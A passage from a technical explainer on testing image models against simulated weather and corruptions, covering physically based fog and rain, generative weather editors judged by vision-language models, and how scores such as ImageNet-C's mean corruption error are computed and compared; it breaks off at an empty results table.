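The near vehicles remain easy to tell apart, while the far ones have almost the same brightness as the fog. ImageNet-C's weakest fog typically multiplies contrast by 0.4 across the whole image, whereas the physical formula gives this reduction only at about 92 metres.

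Meteorologists define visibility as the greatest distance at which at least 5% of the light gets through, or about $3/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the fog's attenuation coefficient. Foggy Cityscapes comes in five versions, with visibilities of roughly 600, 300, 150, 100 and 50 metres. Because these severity levels are physical distances, a developer could compare them with the visibility in a weather report.

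Finding the distances is the hard part of simulating fog. Cityscapes photographs were taken in pairs by two side-by-side cameras, and a nearby object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. Distances calculated from these shifts have large holes and errors. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore discarded pixels whose colours differed between the views and divided each image into about 2,000 small patches. They fitted a flat surface to each patch with enough reliable distances, and gave the other patches the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. A final filter smoothed the fog without blurring it across the edges of objects.

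The more careful distance estimates seem to have made the simulated images more useful. A segmentation network trained on clear Cityscapes images scored 34.9 mIoU on 101 photographs of real fog. Further training on simulated fog raised the score to 36.2 when the program filled the holes with the nearest known distance, and to 37.8 when it used the full procedure. The better distances more than doubled the gain, although the test set is small.

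Most Cityscapes scenes have clear skies, and even with accurate distances, adding fog to them leaves sharp shadows that real fog would have softened. For their high-quality set, Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast scenes in which the program had taken the airlight colour from the sky, which left 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images. They also added fog to 20,000 other images without this check, so anyone using Foggy Cityscapes needs to know which part they have.

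The formula also assumes that fog density and airlight are the same throughout the scene. Airlight is generally uniform only by day, because at night each headlight and street lamp lights up the fog around it.

### Rain measured in millimetres per hour

Rain is harder to simulate because individual drops are visible. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette built a program that adds rain to a photograph at a chosen rainfall rate (*Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, 2019). They describe about 10 mm per hour as moderate and more than 50 mm as heavy. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues extended the method (*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, 2020).

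Most drops are too small or too far away to fill a pixel. At 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of them cover a pixel or more in the setup that the researchers calculated. Together, the rest dim the scene much as fog does, and the share of light that gets through is

$$e^{-0.312\,R^{0.67}\,d},$$

where $R$ is the rainfall rate and $d$ is the distance in kilometres. At 50 mm per hour, about 42% of the light from an object 200 metres away reaches the camera. By the 5% rule, this corresponds to a visibility of about 700 metres, so even heavy rain veils the scene slightly less than the thinnest fog in Foggy Cityscapes.

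The program then draws the larger drops one by one. A physics simulator calculates where each drop starts and ends during the exposure, accounting for the camera's lens and the car's speed. The program picks the best match from a library of 20 photorealistic streaks, each with ten variants to show how drops wobble, and stretches it to fit the path. A drop acts as a wide-angle lens and gathers light from about 165 degrees, more than the camera can see, so the program estimates the surrounding light from the photograph and uses it to set the streak's brightness. It then blurs streaks that are out of focus and blends the streaks into the image. Finally, it restores the image's original average brightness, because a camera's automatic exposure would compensate for the dimmer light.

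The result has rain in the air but a dry road. To add wetness, Tremblay and colleagues used CycleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones, pushing the first to make more realistic images. CycleGAN learned from separate collections of clear and rainy photographs in nuScenes, a driving dataset, and didn't need photographs of the same street in both conditions. They also made a hybrid by drawing physically simulated rain streaks on top of CycleGAN's output.

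In one study, 67 people rated how realistic the rain looked in 42 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs averaged 0.77, CycleGAN images 0.68, images from a hybrid of CycleGAN and a physical renderer 0.52, and images from the physical renderer alone 0.44. Three earlier methods scored between 0.08 and 0.30. In a follow-up, participants found the wetness convincing in CycleGAN's images but not the falling rain, while in the physical renderer's images they found the falling rain convincing but not the wetness.

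In the 2019 study, 35 people gave an earlier version of the physical renderer a realism score of 0.57. Real photographs scored 0.78, almost the same as in 2020. The renderer's drop from 0.57 to 0.44 may be due to the choice of images or to more convincing competing methods in the second study, and in either case the score depends on more than the method itself.

CycleGAN makes different kinds of mistakes from the renderer. In one image, the wet street reflects a pole that does not exist. Its images are also often blurry throughout, probably because the rainy training photographs had drops on the lens and the network could not separate the drops from the scene. CycleGAN offers no control over the amount of rain, so researchers cannot use it to find the rainfall rate at which a model begins to fail.

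Tremblay and colleagues then tested whether training on simulated rain improves performance in real rain. YOLOv2, an object detector, scored 32.5 mAP on clear nuScenes images and 16.3 on rainy ones. Further training on 1,000 images with physically rendered rain raised the rainy score to 19.7. Training on the hybrid images worked equally well, while training on CycleGAN's images raised the score to 18.1. Training with physically rendered rain also raised a segmentation network's score in real rain from 18.7 to 25.6, although this test used only 25 hand-labelled rainy images.

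The researchers call these gains "quite modest", and part of the detector's gain might come from training on 1,000 additional street scenes, since they report no comparison with a detector trained further on clear versions of the same images. It is also surprising that the streaks helped at all, because the real rainy images in nuScenes show dark skies and blurred drops on the lens but no visible falling rain.

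Physical rendering is also slow. Rendering rain of 100 mm per hour on one Cityscapes image takes about 125 seconds on a single processor core, so the 2,995 images the researchers used would take more than 100 hours. This is acceptable for a test set made once, but too slow for generating new random rain at every training step.

### Blur, light and obstruction in three dimensions

Distance information can also improve other simulated disturbances. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the scene's geometry. Its fog follows the same formula as Foggy Cityscapes. To simulate focus blur, the program splits the scene into layers by distance, keeps one layer sharp, blurs the others according to their distance from it, and recombines them.

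Simulating motion blur takes more work. The program turns the photograph into a cloud of coloured 3D points, moves a virtual camera through it and averages the views, so near objects smear more than distant ones. A separate method fills in the newly visible background with plausible content.

Simulating lighting and obstruction usually requires a full 3D model of the scene. With one, the program can add a camera flash, or place a lamp outside the frame so that objects cast shadows. It can also move the viewpoint until a plant partly hides a fridge, which is more natural than covering the fridge with a grey rectangle. Such models are available for some indoor scans but rarely for ordinary photographs. To simulate darkness without a 3D model, the set offers low-light noise, which dims the picture and adds sensor noise but cannot add a light source such as a street lamp.

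Simulating fog or focus blur in a photograph requires only the distances to objects in the scene, which a neural network can estimate from a single photograph. Kar and colleagues applied these effects to 1,280 indoor images, once with estimated distances and once with true ones, and measured the size of a vision model's errors on each version. The errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.90 for blur with the focus on near objects, 0.78 for fog and 0.69 for blur with the focus on far objects. Estimated distances are therefore a usable substitute for true ones, though a weaker one for fog and for blur with the focus on far objects.

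Kar and colleagues set the severities of the geometry-aware corruptions by matching them to their flat counterparts on a standard measure of image similarity. Severity 3 motion blur in their set therefore changes images about as much on average as severity 3 motion blur in the older benchmark, so comparing the two mainly shows the effect of where in the image the changes fall.

### Weather from generative models

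Newer generative editors mostly use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image step by step. A user supplies a clear photograph and an instruction such as "make this a snowy day", and the model produces a new image guided by both, without anyone having to write rules for how snow settles on a parked car.

The main difficulty with driving video is finding training examples, since nobody can film the same traffic twice in different weather. In *Controllable Weather Synthesis and Removal with Video Diffusion Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to remove weather from video, using computer-generated streets rendered with and without weather and matching pairs of pictures from an image generator. They then ran this model on 4,600 real clips of storms and snowfall, and used the resulting pairs of real weather and artificial clear video to train the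 model that adds weather.

The system has separate strength settings for cloud, fog, falling rain, falling snow, puddles and snow cover, so a tester can add puddles without rain or increase the snow step by step. These strengths have no physical unit, unlike a rainfall rate.

In *RealWeather*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on real bad-weather video paired with artificially cleared copies. The model adds details such as tyre splashes, moving wipers and reflections on wet roads. They found that it could distort the scene, so they trained it further with a reward for keeping lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in place. A segmentation model outlined these objects before and after the model added weather, and the reward rose with the overlap between the outlines.

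The average overlap increased from 0.54 to 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Training rewarded this same overlap, so the test is generous, and the remaining mismatch is still large. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, gave RealWeather 4.99 for realism and its closest competitor, AutoAWG, 4.82. Both measures are automated, so neither shows whether a person would accept the video or whether its labels remain correct.

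### Comparing flat edits with generative ones

*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compares rule-based and generative methods on the same 40 clear daytime photographs from ACDC. Six methods each produced fog, rain, snow and night versions of every photograph. Two were the rule-based libraries imgaug and Albumentations, and four were generative editors: Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Black Forest Labs' Flux Kontext.

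Three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the edited images. Each model compared the edited image with the original and answered yes if it judged the weather or darkness convincing and the rest of the scene unchanged, and no otherwise. Each simulation method received up to 480 verdicts. The models also judged 40 real ACDC photographs of each condition.

| Images | All | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
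|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albumentations | 24.2% | 64.2% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| imgaug | 26.3% | 61.7% | 19.3% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Flux Kontext | 62.6% | 73.9% | 65.8% | 92.5% | 17.6% |
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.8% | 91.6% | 81.7% | 85.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.2% | 92.4% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 94.8% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 92.5% | 95.8% |
| Real photographs | 96.0% | 99.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% | 100% |

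The percentages are acceptance rates, and a few of those for rain and snow were calculated from the study's totals and rejection counts. The best generative editor's overall rate was 3.6 times that of imgaug. Fog was the only condition in which the jury accepted more than half of the two libraries' images, which makes sense because lower contrast and a pale haze give a fair impression of fog. For night scenes, Flux Kontext did little better than the libraries because many of its pictures were almost black.

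The libraries' scores apply only to the recipes in the study, which used generic operations such as added noise for rain and snow, lower brightness for fog and a changed brightness curve for night. More careful recipes might do better. The study also includes no geometry-aware method, so it provides little evidence about fog made with the distance formula or rain from a physical renderer. All four generative editors date from 2025, and newer ones may be better.

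The jury accepted 93.3% of both Qwen's rain images and the real rain photographs, but this doesn't show that they are equally realistic, because the two figures come from different tests. The judges saw each real photograph on its own and only had to decide whether it showed the stated condition. For the edited images, the scene also had to be unchanged, which makes their score more impressive. But an editor prompted to add visible streaks and wet surfaces may produce rain that is more obvious than real rain, which would make its images easier to accept.

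Ruck and colleagues suggest that some real photographs failed because the weather was too mild. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sakaridis and colleagues kept only the parts of their ACDC recordings where the condition was intense.

The prompts also affected how difficult the images were. The night prompt asked for an "evening/twilight atmosphere" in which objects remained clearly visible. Such an image can look convincing but still be a much easier test than an image of an unlit road at midnight.

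### False weather or a changed scene

The judges gave a reason for each rejection, and Ruck and colleagues had a second group of language models sort the 1,036 reasons. For imgaug, 97.5% of the classifications were for unrealistic appearance alone, and none were for a changed scene alone. A changed scene alone accounted for 74.0% of the classifications for GPT-Image-1 and 66.7% for Qwen. In one example, Qwen added convincing fog but removed a black car and a white van.

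Rule-based edits therefore tend to look unrealistic but preserve the scene, while the better generative edits tend to look real but sometimes alter it. Altered scenes are harder for a tester to handle. If an edit removes a car but leaves its label, an object detector that correctly reports an empty road gets a lower score. Unrealistic fog keeps the labels accurate unless it hides the objects.

The percentages cover only rejected images, so they overstate how often edits alter content. The jury rejected about 5% of Qwen's edits, two thirds of them for altered content alone, or about 3.5% of all verdicts. The figure for GPT-Image-1 is about 10.5%. The true rates could be higher, because a judge looking at a whole street may miss a moved lane marking or a missing cyclist in the distance. A careful tester would compare each labelled object before and after the edit.

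The pattern has exceptions. Gemini's edits were rejected more often for their appearance than for their content. Albumentations sometimes damaged the scene, for example by overexposing a "snowy" street until most of its detail disappeared.

### How far can the automated judges be trusted?

Of the three judges, Claude accepted 75.9% of the edited images, GPT-4o 72.2% and Gemini only 43.8%. But Gemini also accepted 99.4% of the real photographs, the highest share of the three, so it was not simply stricter about everything. It may have detected traces of editing that the others missed.

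Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. Despite the weaker agreement with Gemini, every jury the researchers tried ranked the four generative editors in the same order and above both libraries. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single acceptance rate. For example, imgaug's rate falls from 26.3% to 1.3% when Gemini is the only judge.

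Gemini also scored its own edits lower than the full jury did. Ruck and colleagues read this as possible self-criticism, but the gap was even larger for GPT-Image-1's edits, so Gemini's general tendency to give lower scores is enough to explain the result.

No people rated the images in the 2026 study. The researchers cite earlier work in which model and human ratings of general image edits correlated at roughly 0.72 to 0.94, but acknowledge that this may not carry over to weather. The rain study offers some independent support, since its 67 participants also preferred learned rain to hand-built rain, though with older methods. All four researchers on the 2026 study work at Advai, a company that tests AI systems, so they may have a commercial interest in automated evaluation.

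As a second check, Ruck and colleagues measured how closely the edited images resembled real ones to a neural network. The network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes its content. For one network, CLIP, the list has 768 numbers. The researchers calculated the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ of the embeddings of real photographs for each condition $k$. The Mahalanobis distance of an edited image with embedding $z$ is then

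$$d_k(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k)}.$$

If a single number describes each image, this distance is how many standard deviations the image lies from the average. When there are many numbers, the distance also uses the covariance matrix to account for those that rise and fall together.

An edited image may be far from the average foggy photograph simply because it shows an unusual bridge. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance for cases in which such shared content hides the difference of interest. Ruck and colleagues' version subtracts the distance $d_0$ to all the adverse-condition photographs taken together:

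$$d_{\text{rel}}(z) = d_k(z) - d_0(z).$$

If the bridge image is 40 units from the foggy photographs and 38 from the whole collection, its relative distance is 2. The bridge adds to both distances, so subtracting one from the other largely removes its effect. A lower relative distance means a closer match to the intended condition.

On CLIP's embeddings, the generative editors averaged between 46.5 and 99.9, imgaug 201.5 and Albumentations 299.6. Real photographs left out of the calculation averaged between 0.2 and 3.2, depending on the condition. The generative editors therefore did better on both checks. The study also reports how many times closer one method is than another, but these ratios mean little because the measure is a difference that can be zero or negative.

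Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found severe violations of the distance's assumption that embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the relative version becomes less effective when embeddings contain many numbers. The second network in the study, DINOv3, produces 1,024 numbers per image, but ACDC has only about 1,000 photographs per condition. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer than 1,024 images has no inverse, so the calculation must use some adjustment, which the study does not describe.

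ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it in clear weather. An edited clear image may therefore differ from a real photograph of rain partly because it was not taken through glass.

The jury's verdicts and the distances conflicted most for night images. Some nearly black images from Flux Kontext had low distances, from 92 to 142, although all three judges rejected them. Images from Gemini and Qwen that all three accepted had distances of 337 to 406. After looking at such cases, Ruck and colleagues concluded that the jury was the better guide. This is reasonable for the black images, which contain little to test. But the prompt had asked for twilight, so the accepted images may not look much like real night, and their large distances may be partly correct.

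### Does a more realistic image make a better test?

A simulated image is a good test if a vision model makes the same mistakes on it as in the real condition. Looking real to people is neither necessary nor sufficient. The JPEG compression in ImageNet-C's files, for example, is hard to see but sharply lowered a classifier's accuracy on noisy images. A generative editor usually redraws the whole picture, so it can replace the camera's fine texture with its own even in areas the weather wouldn't affect. A model may then fail because of the redrawing rather than the weather. Testers can check for this by having the editor reproduce the clear photograph without adding weather and running the model on the copy.

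Training experiments also suggest that more realistic-looking images don't always improve a model more. CycleGAN's rain looked the most realistic to people, yet it helped the object detector least. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained object detectors on clear ACDC images together with altered copies, then tested them on ACDC's real adverse conditions. The detectors scored 33.3 with copies made by ordinary imgaug operations, 33.9 with copies from a GAN trained on simulated driving scenes, and 32.8 and 32.5 with copies from two versions that added diffusion to make the scenes more photorealistic. Detectors trained with real adverse images instead of altered copies scored 39.1. These results are only indirect evidence about testing, because training on unrealistic images can still improve a model.

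A more direct test is to compare a model's errors on simulated and real images. Kar and colleagues did something close to this with 200 images in which either near or far objects were in focus. They made one version of each image with their own program and another with Adobe After Effects, a professional editing package. A vision model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The uniform defocus blur from the older benchmark matched After Effects less well. But After Effects is also software, so this comparison would miss any error the two programs share.

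Because ACDC pairs photographs taken in bad weather with clear ones, a tester could add fog to a clear photograph and check whether a model misses the same kinds of object as in the matching photograph of real fog. Ruck and colleagues used ACDC photographs and found which edited images look convincing, but they did not run a driving model on their edits to learn which ones would reveal how a car's vision system fails.

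## How is a model's robustness to corrupted images scored?

A full ImageNet-C test produces 76 error rates for each model: one for clean images and one for each of the fifteen corruptions at each of the five severities. Researchers usually reduce these to a single number to rank models. Doing so involves several choices, which can change which of two models ranks higher.

### The ImageNet-C protocol

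Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed in 2019 that developers train a model on ImageNet, plus any other data they like, and then test it on the corrupted validation photographs. They asked developers not to train on the fifteen test corruptions, and to say so if they did. Developers may train with cropping, mirroring and other distortions such as uniform noise. They can tune settings on four extra corruptions instead of on the test itself.

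Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that model $f$ misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) divides the model's errors by those of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the fifteen results, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

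A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any kind of image. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}.$$

Averaging this over the corruptions gives the relative mCE. Here is a made-up example with only two corruptions, whose errors are averages over the five severities:

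| | Clean error | Noise error | Brightness error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 90% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20% | 72% | 36% | 70 | 92 |
| Model B | 35% | 81% | 48% | 85 | 78.5 |

Model A's corruption errors are 72/90 = 80% and 36/60 = 60%, so its mCE is 70%. Its relative corruption errors are (72 − 20)/(90 − 40) = 104% and (36 − 20)/(60 − 40) = 80%, so its relative mCE is 92%. Model B has a worse mCE than Model A but a better relative mCE, because its error rises less when images are corrupted.

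A is still the better choice of these two models because it makes fewer mistakes in every column. The relative score is more useful to researchers testing whether a new design resists corruption better or just recognises objects better in general. But a good relative score isn't enough on its own. A program that picks one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random is wrong 99.9% of the time with or without fog, so its relative mCE is zero.

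### Flip probability

ImageNet-P, the companion dataset of gradually changing image sequences, measures whether a model's answer stays the same. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the model gives two different answers:

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with different answers}}{m(n-1)}.$$

Each sequence contains $n-1$ pairs of neighbouring frames. For noise, each frame is compared with the clean first frame instead, because noisy frames don't develop from one another. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten types of change.

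When images gradually changed scale, the predictions of ResNet-18, a small classifier, changed at 15.6% of the steps, or between four and five times in 30 steps, although neighbouring frames look almost identical. The formula uses no labels, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction for every frame gets a perfect score. A more stable model can also be less robust to corruption. The older network VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8).

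### From AlexNet to today's classifiers

ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE is 76.7, and its relative mCE is 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Multiplying the published scores by AlexNet's error rates shows that AlexNet misclassified about 79% of the corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. Corruption therefore raised AlexNet's error by 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the lower mCE came mostly from better overall accuracy, and that "superhuman" classifiers were in fact "decidedly subhuman".

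This was not true of every network the researchers tested. ResNeXt-101, a larger design with a clean error of 21.0%, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. When the researchers ran a noise-removal program on the images before passing them to ResNet-50, the mCE worsened to 82.1, probably because the program also smoothed away detail in images that had no noise. A benchmark containing only noise might not have revealed this side effect.

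*DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C score of 19.6, where lower is better, for a network that learned from unlabelled images. Its predecessor DINOv2 scores 24.1, and two networks that learned from captioned images, PEcore and SigLIP 2, score 22.7 and 30.0. All four scores are well below both ResNet-50's 61% error and its mCE of 76.7. Part of the gap may come from image size, since DINOv3 received images 512 pixels wide instead of the usual 224. Models with similar accuracy on clean images can also differ in robustness. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but clearly worse on corrupted ones.

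### Corruptions already in the training data

Many newer models learn from web images, which are often blurry, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows how these models handle unfamiliar images. They searched LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in a neural network's features. The distance from LAION was about 40 to ImageNet-C and about 70 to their own new benchmark.

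That benchmark, LAION-C, has six distortions that are rare on the web. One replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of a similar colour. Another shifts pieces of the image sideways and separates its colour channels, and a third redraws it as short, bent vertical lines. The remaining three scatter geometric shapes over the picture, paste small pieces of other photographs onto it, or alternately brighten and darken the squares of a grid. The model chooses among sixteen broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

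The best listed model, from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%, and a ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%. On a subset of the images, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, though both models are now old. For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image and two more to answer. They averaged 47.0%, and the best reached 55.2%.

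People still had a small lead on the photograph mosaics, where the best person scored 58.0% and the best model 53.6%. But on the grid of bright and dark squares, the best model scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. The models may rely on different information from people. At the highest severity, the pasted pieces cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models that still succeed use what remains of the background. Models and people also tended to fail on different images. Their agreement beyond chance was only 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement.

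Li and colleagues then trained one model on the six distortions. Its accuracy on the strongest vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. The distorted images evidently still contain enough information to identify the objects. The increase also shows how much training on a test's distortions can raise a model's score, which is the researchers' concern about ImageNet-C.

The low scores on LAION-C are weaker support for their argument, because the researchers chose the highest severity so that either people or an ordinary model could only guess. The two benchmarks also rank models fairly similarly. Across 40 models, the rank correlation was 0.66, so both benchmarks rank the same model higher in about 83% of pairs, ignoring ties.

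ImageNet-C remains a reasonable test for a developer whose cameras produce noisy images, since it doesn't matter where the model learned to cope with noise. It is much less suitable for predicting how a web-trained model will handle an unanticipated disturbance.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models answer questions about images, so testers measure how many answers become wrong when the image is corrupted. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven publicly downloadable multimodal models in 133 settings, made up of 42 corruptions at three severities each and seven edits without a severity, such as turning the image upside down.

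On clean images, the nine models in the main comparison correctly answered 85% to 91% of the questions in MMBench, a test of visual understanding. Most mild corruptions lowered their accuracy by no more than a percentage point, but every model lost between 26 and 34 points under at least one setting. The most harmful corruptions were resampling and elastic distortion, which disturb the arrangement of the pixels. Saxena and colleagues suggest that such changes disrupt the small patches these models divide an image into.

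Turning the image upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Some of this drop may come from the scoring rather than the models. The expected answers stayed the same, but the edit may change the right answer to a question about the colour of a car or what is above a table.

A model can also answer some questions without looking at the image, using only the wording and general knowledge. Saxena and colleagues therefore removed the images and measured how far accuracy fell, which they call the visual gain. Their relative corruption error is the loss caused by a corruption divided by this gain:

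$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{corrupted accuracy}}{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy without images}}.$$

An RCE of 100% means that the corrupted image helps the model no more than having no image. The measure becomes unreliable when a model barely uses the images. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of specialist knowledge, Qwen3-VL-4B had the best average RCE of the nine models, at −6.8%, but ranked sixth by mCE. The negative RCE implies that corruption improved its answers, but its visual gain was only 7.1 points, so the improvement was about half a point, or fewer than three of the 532 questions.

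The hardest corruption depends on the models and the task. In 2022, Qiu and colleagues found that zoom blur hurt models most when they matched images with captions, while glass blur was one of the two mildest corruptions. Zoom blur is still among the worst in the 2026 results, but even weak glass blur lowers models' MMBench scores by about 8 points.

Commercial models are also vulnerable. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) tests commercial and downloadable multimodal models on degraded medical images and finds some fragility in every skill it measures. Models that can generate images aren't necessarily robust either. In *CLEAR* (2026), Emu3 and Janus-Pro, which can generate images as well as interpret them, averaged about 49 on heavily degraded images, while Qwen2.5-VL, which only interprets them, averaged 62.

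### Choosing the reference model

Dividing by a reference model's errors gives more weight to corruptions on which the reference made fewer errors. AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of images with changed brightness and 92.3% of images with impulse noise, so an extra percentage point of error under brightness adds 1.6 times as much to the mCE as one under impulse noise. In the relative mCE, which subtracts AlexNet's clean error, it adds almost four times as much.

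These weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A has errors of 20% under brightness and 60% under noise, and model B has errors of 30% and 48%. The plain averages are 40% for A and 39% for B, so B is ahead. If the reference model's errors are 40% and 80%, A's mCE is 62.5 and B's is 67.5, so A is ahead.

The reference model also differs between studies. Saxena and colleagues report an mCE of 62.9 for their best model on MMBench, relative to Gemma-3-12B, a multimodal model from Google. ResNeXt-101 has a similar mCE of 62.2 on ImageNet-C, but the two scores can't be compared directly because the latter is relative to AlexNet. *ODF-Net* (2026) uses "mCE" for the plain average error, with no reference model, and warns readers not to compare it with the normalised version. If studies also published the plain error rates, readers could recalculate the score with any reference model.

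### Which corruptions and severities count

An average also depends on which corruptions are included. ImageNet-C has three types of noise, and models tend to do about equally well on all of them. ResNet-50's corruption errors, for example, are 80, 82 and 83. Noise therefore gets a fifth of the weight in the mCE, although the three results contain little more information than one. If a new training method lowers all three by 30 points, the mCE falls by 6. The same improvement on contrast alone lowers it by 2. Testers could average the noise results before combining them with the rest, but grouping corruptions by name is not always right, since glass blur behaves more like noise than like other blurs.

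A single corruption can change which model scores as more robust. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measures the share of clean accuracy that video models keep under six corruptions. With all six, the older V-JEPA 1 scores slightly higher than V-JEPA 2.1, at 87.4% against 87.2%. Without elastic distortion, V-JEPA 2.1 leads by 97.2% to 93.1%. The paper's stated reason for leaving out elastic distortion is that it pushes every model towards very low accuracy. But if the averages weight each corruption equally, V-JEPA 2.1 kept only about 37% of its clean accuracy under elastic distortion, compared with about 59% for V-JEPA 1, so leaving it out would hide a real weakness of the newer model.

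Researchers also disagree about which severities to include. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for adjusting a model's internal representations, excludes severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. By contrast, the convention in test-time adaptation, where a model updates itself during use with the unlabelled images it receives, is to report results only for severity 5. *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) follows this convention, and Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) survey the approach in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*. These severity 5 scores are not comparable with averages over all five severities. They also measure something different from scores under the 2019 protocol, because the model learns from the corrupted images during the test.

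Severity does not reliably predict difficulty. In Saxena and colleagues' test, the strongest darkening lowered models' MMBench scores by 1.6 points on average, while the weakest glass blur lowered them by 8.1. Glass blur even did more harm at low severity than at high severity. In *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026), a multimodal model's accuracy rose from 56.8% under mild overexposure to 60.5% under the strongest. Chance could explain part of a difference this small, but a model that passes at severity 3 may still fail at severity 1.

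### Gradual changes in strength

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, replaced the fixed pixel operations with a diffusion model whose output they could change gradually, for example from a clear scene to one deep in snow. They trained a small add-on to the diffusion model for each combination of class and shift, and multiplied its effect by an adjustable number called the scale. Their 14 shifts include snow, fog, sandstorms, cartoons and paintings. Because the images are generated from scratch, some no longer show the right object, so a filter removes them. Human viewers found that about 1% of the remaining images were still wrong.

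With a continuous scale, a tester can look for a model's failure point, the smallest scale $s$ at which classifier $f$ gets an image $X(s)$ of class $c$ wrong:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}.$$

Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, but many models failed abruptly at a scale of about 1.5 as images became more cartoon-like. An average over all scales would not show this difference.

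Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with the scale. One of them was a standard vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. When the researchers made images look more like paintings, the ViT beat the other designs at low scales but did worse at high ones. For the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every scale. The researchers recommend reporting accuracy at each scale instead of one average, so that developers can choose a model based on whether they expect light snow or blizzards, for example.

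As with other generative methods, the diffusion model may change more than the weather, so not every failure is due to the snow itself.

Models' rankings can change with the type of disturbance as well as its strength, even on measures other than accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether the confidence of 16 networks matches their accuracy on corrupted satellite images. Swin-Tiny had the best match under cloud at severity 2 and above, but ranked in the middle under motion blur. Almost all the networks became more overconfident as severity rose. mCE does not measure this because it counts only right and wrong answers.

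### Average or worst case

Average accuracy can hide differences between corruptions. A model that is right 90% of the time on fourteen corruptions and never right on the fifteenth averages 84%, the same as a model that is right 84% of the time on all fifteen. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives average ImageNet-C accuracies of 25.7% for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and 25.8% for TDA, a method that adapts CLIP during the test. TDA was less accurate than CLIP on all three types of noise (9.6% versus 13.0% on Gaussian noise) but more accurate on pixelated images (38.8% versus 33.0%).

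Saxena and colleagues therefore report two further measures. One is the largest drop in accuracy across the 133 settings. The other is the share of settings that cause a severe failure, which they define as a loss of more than a tenth of the model's clean accuracy. These are some of their results on MMBench:

| Model | Clean accuracy | mCE | Severe failures | Largest drop |
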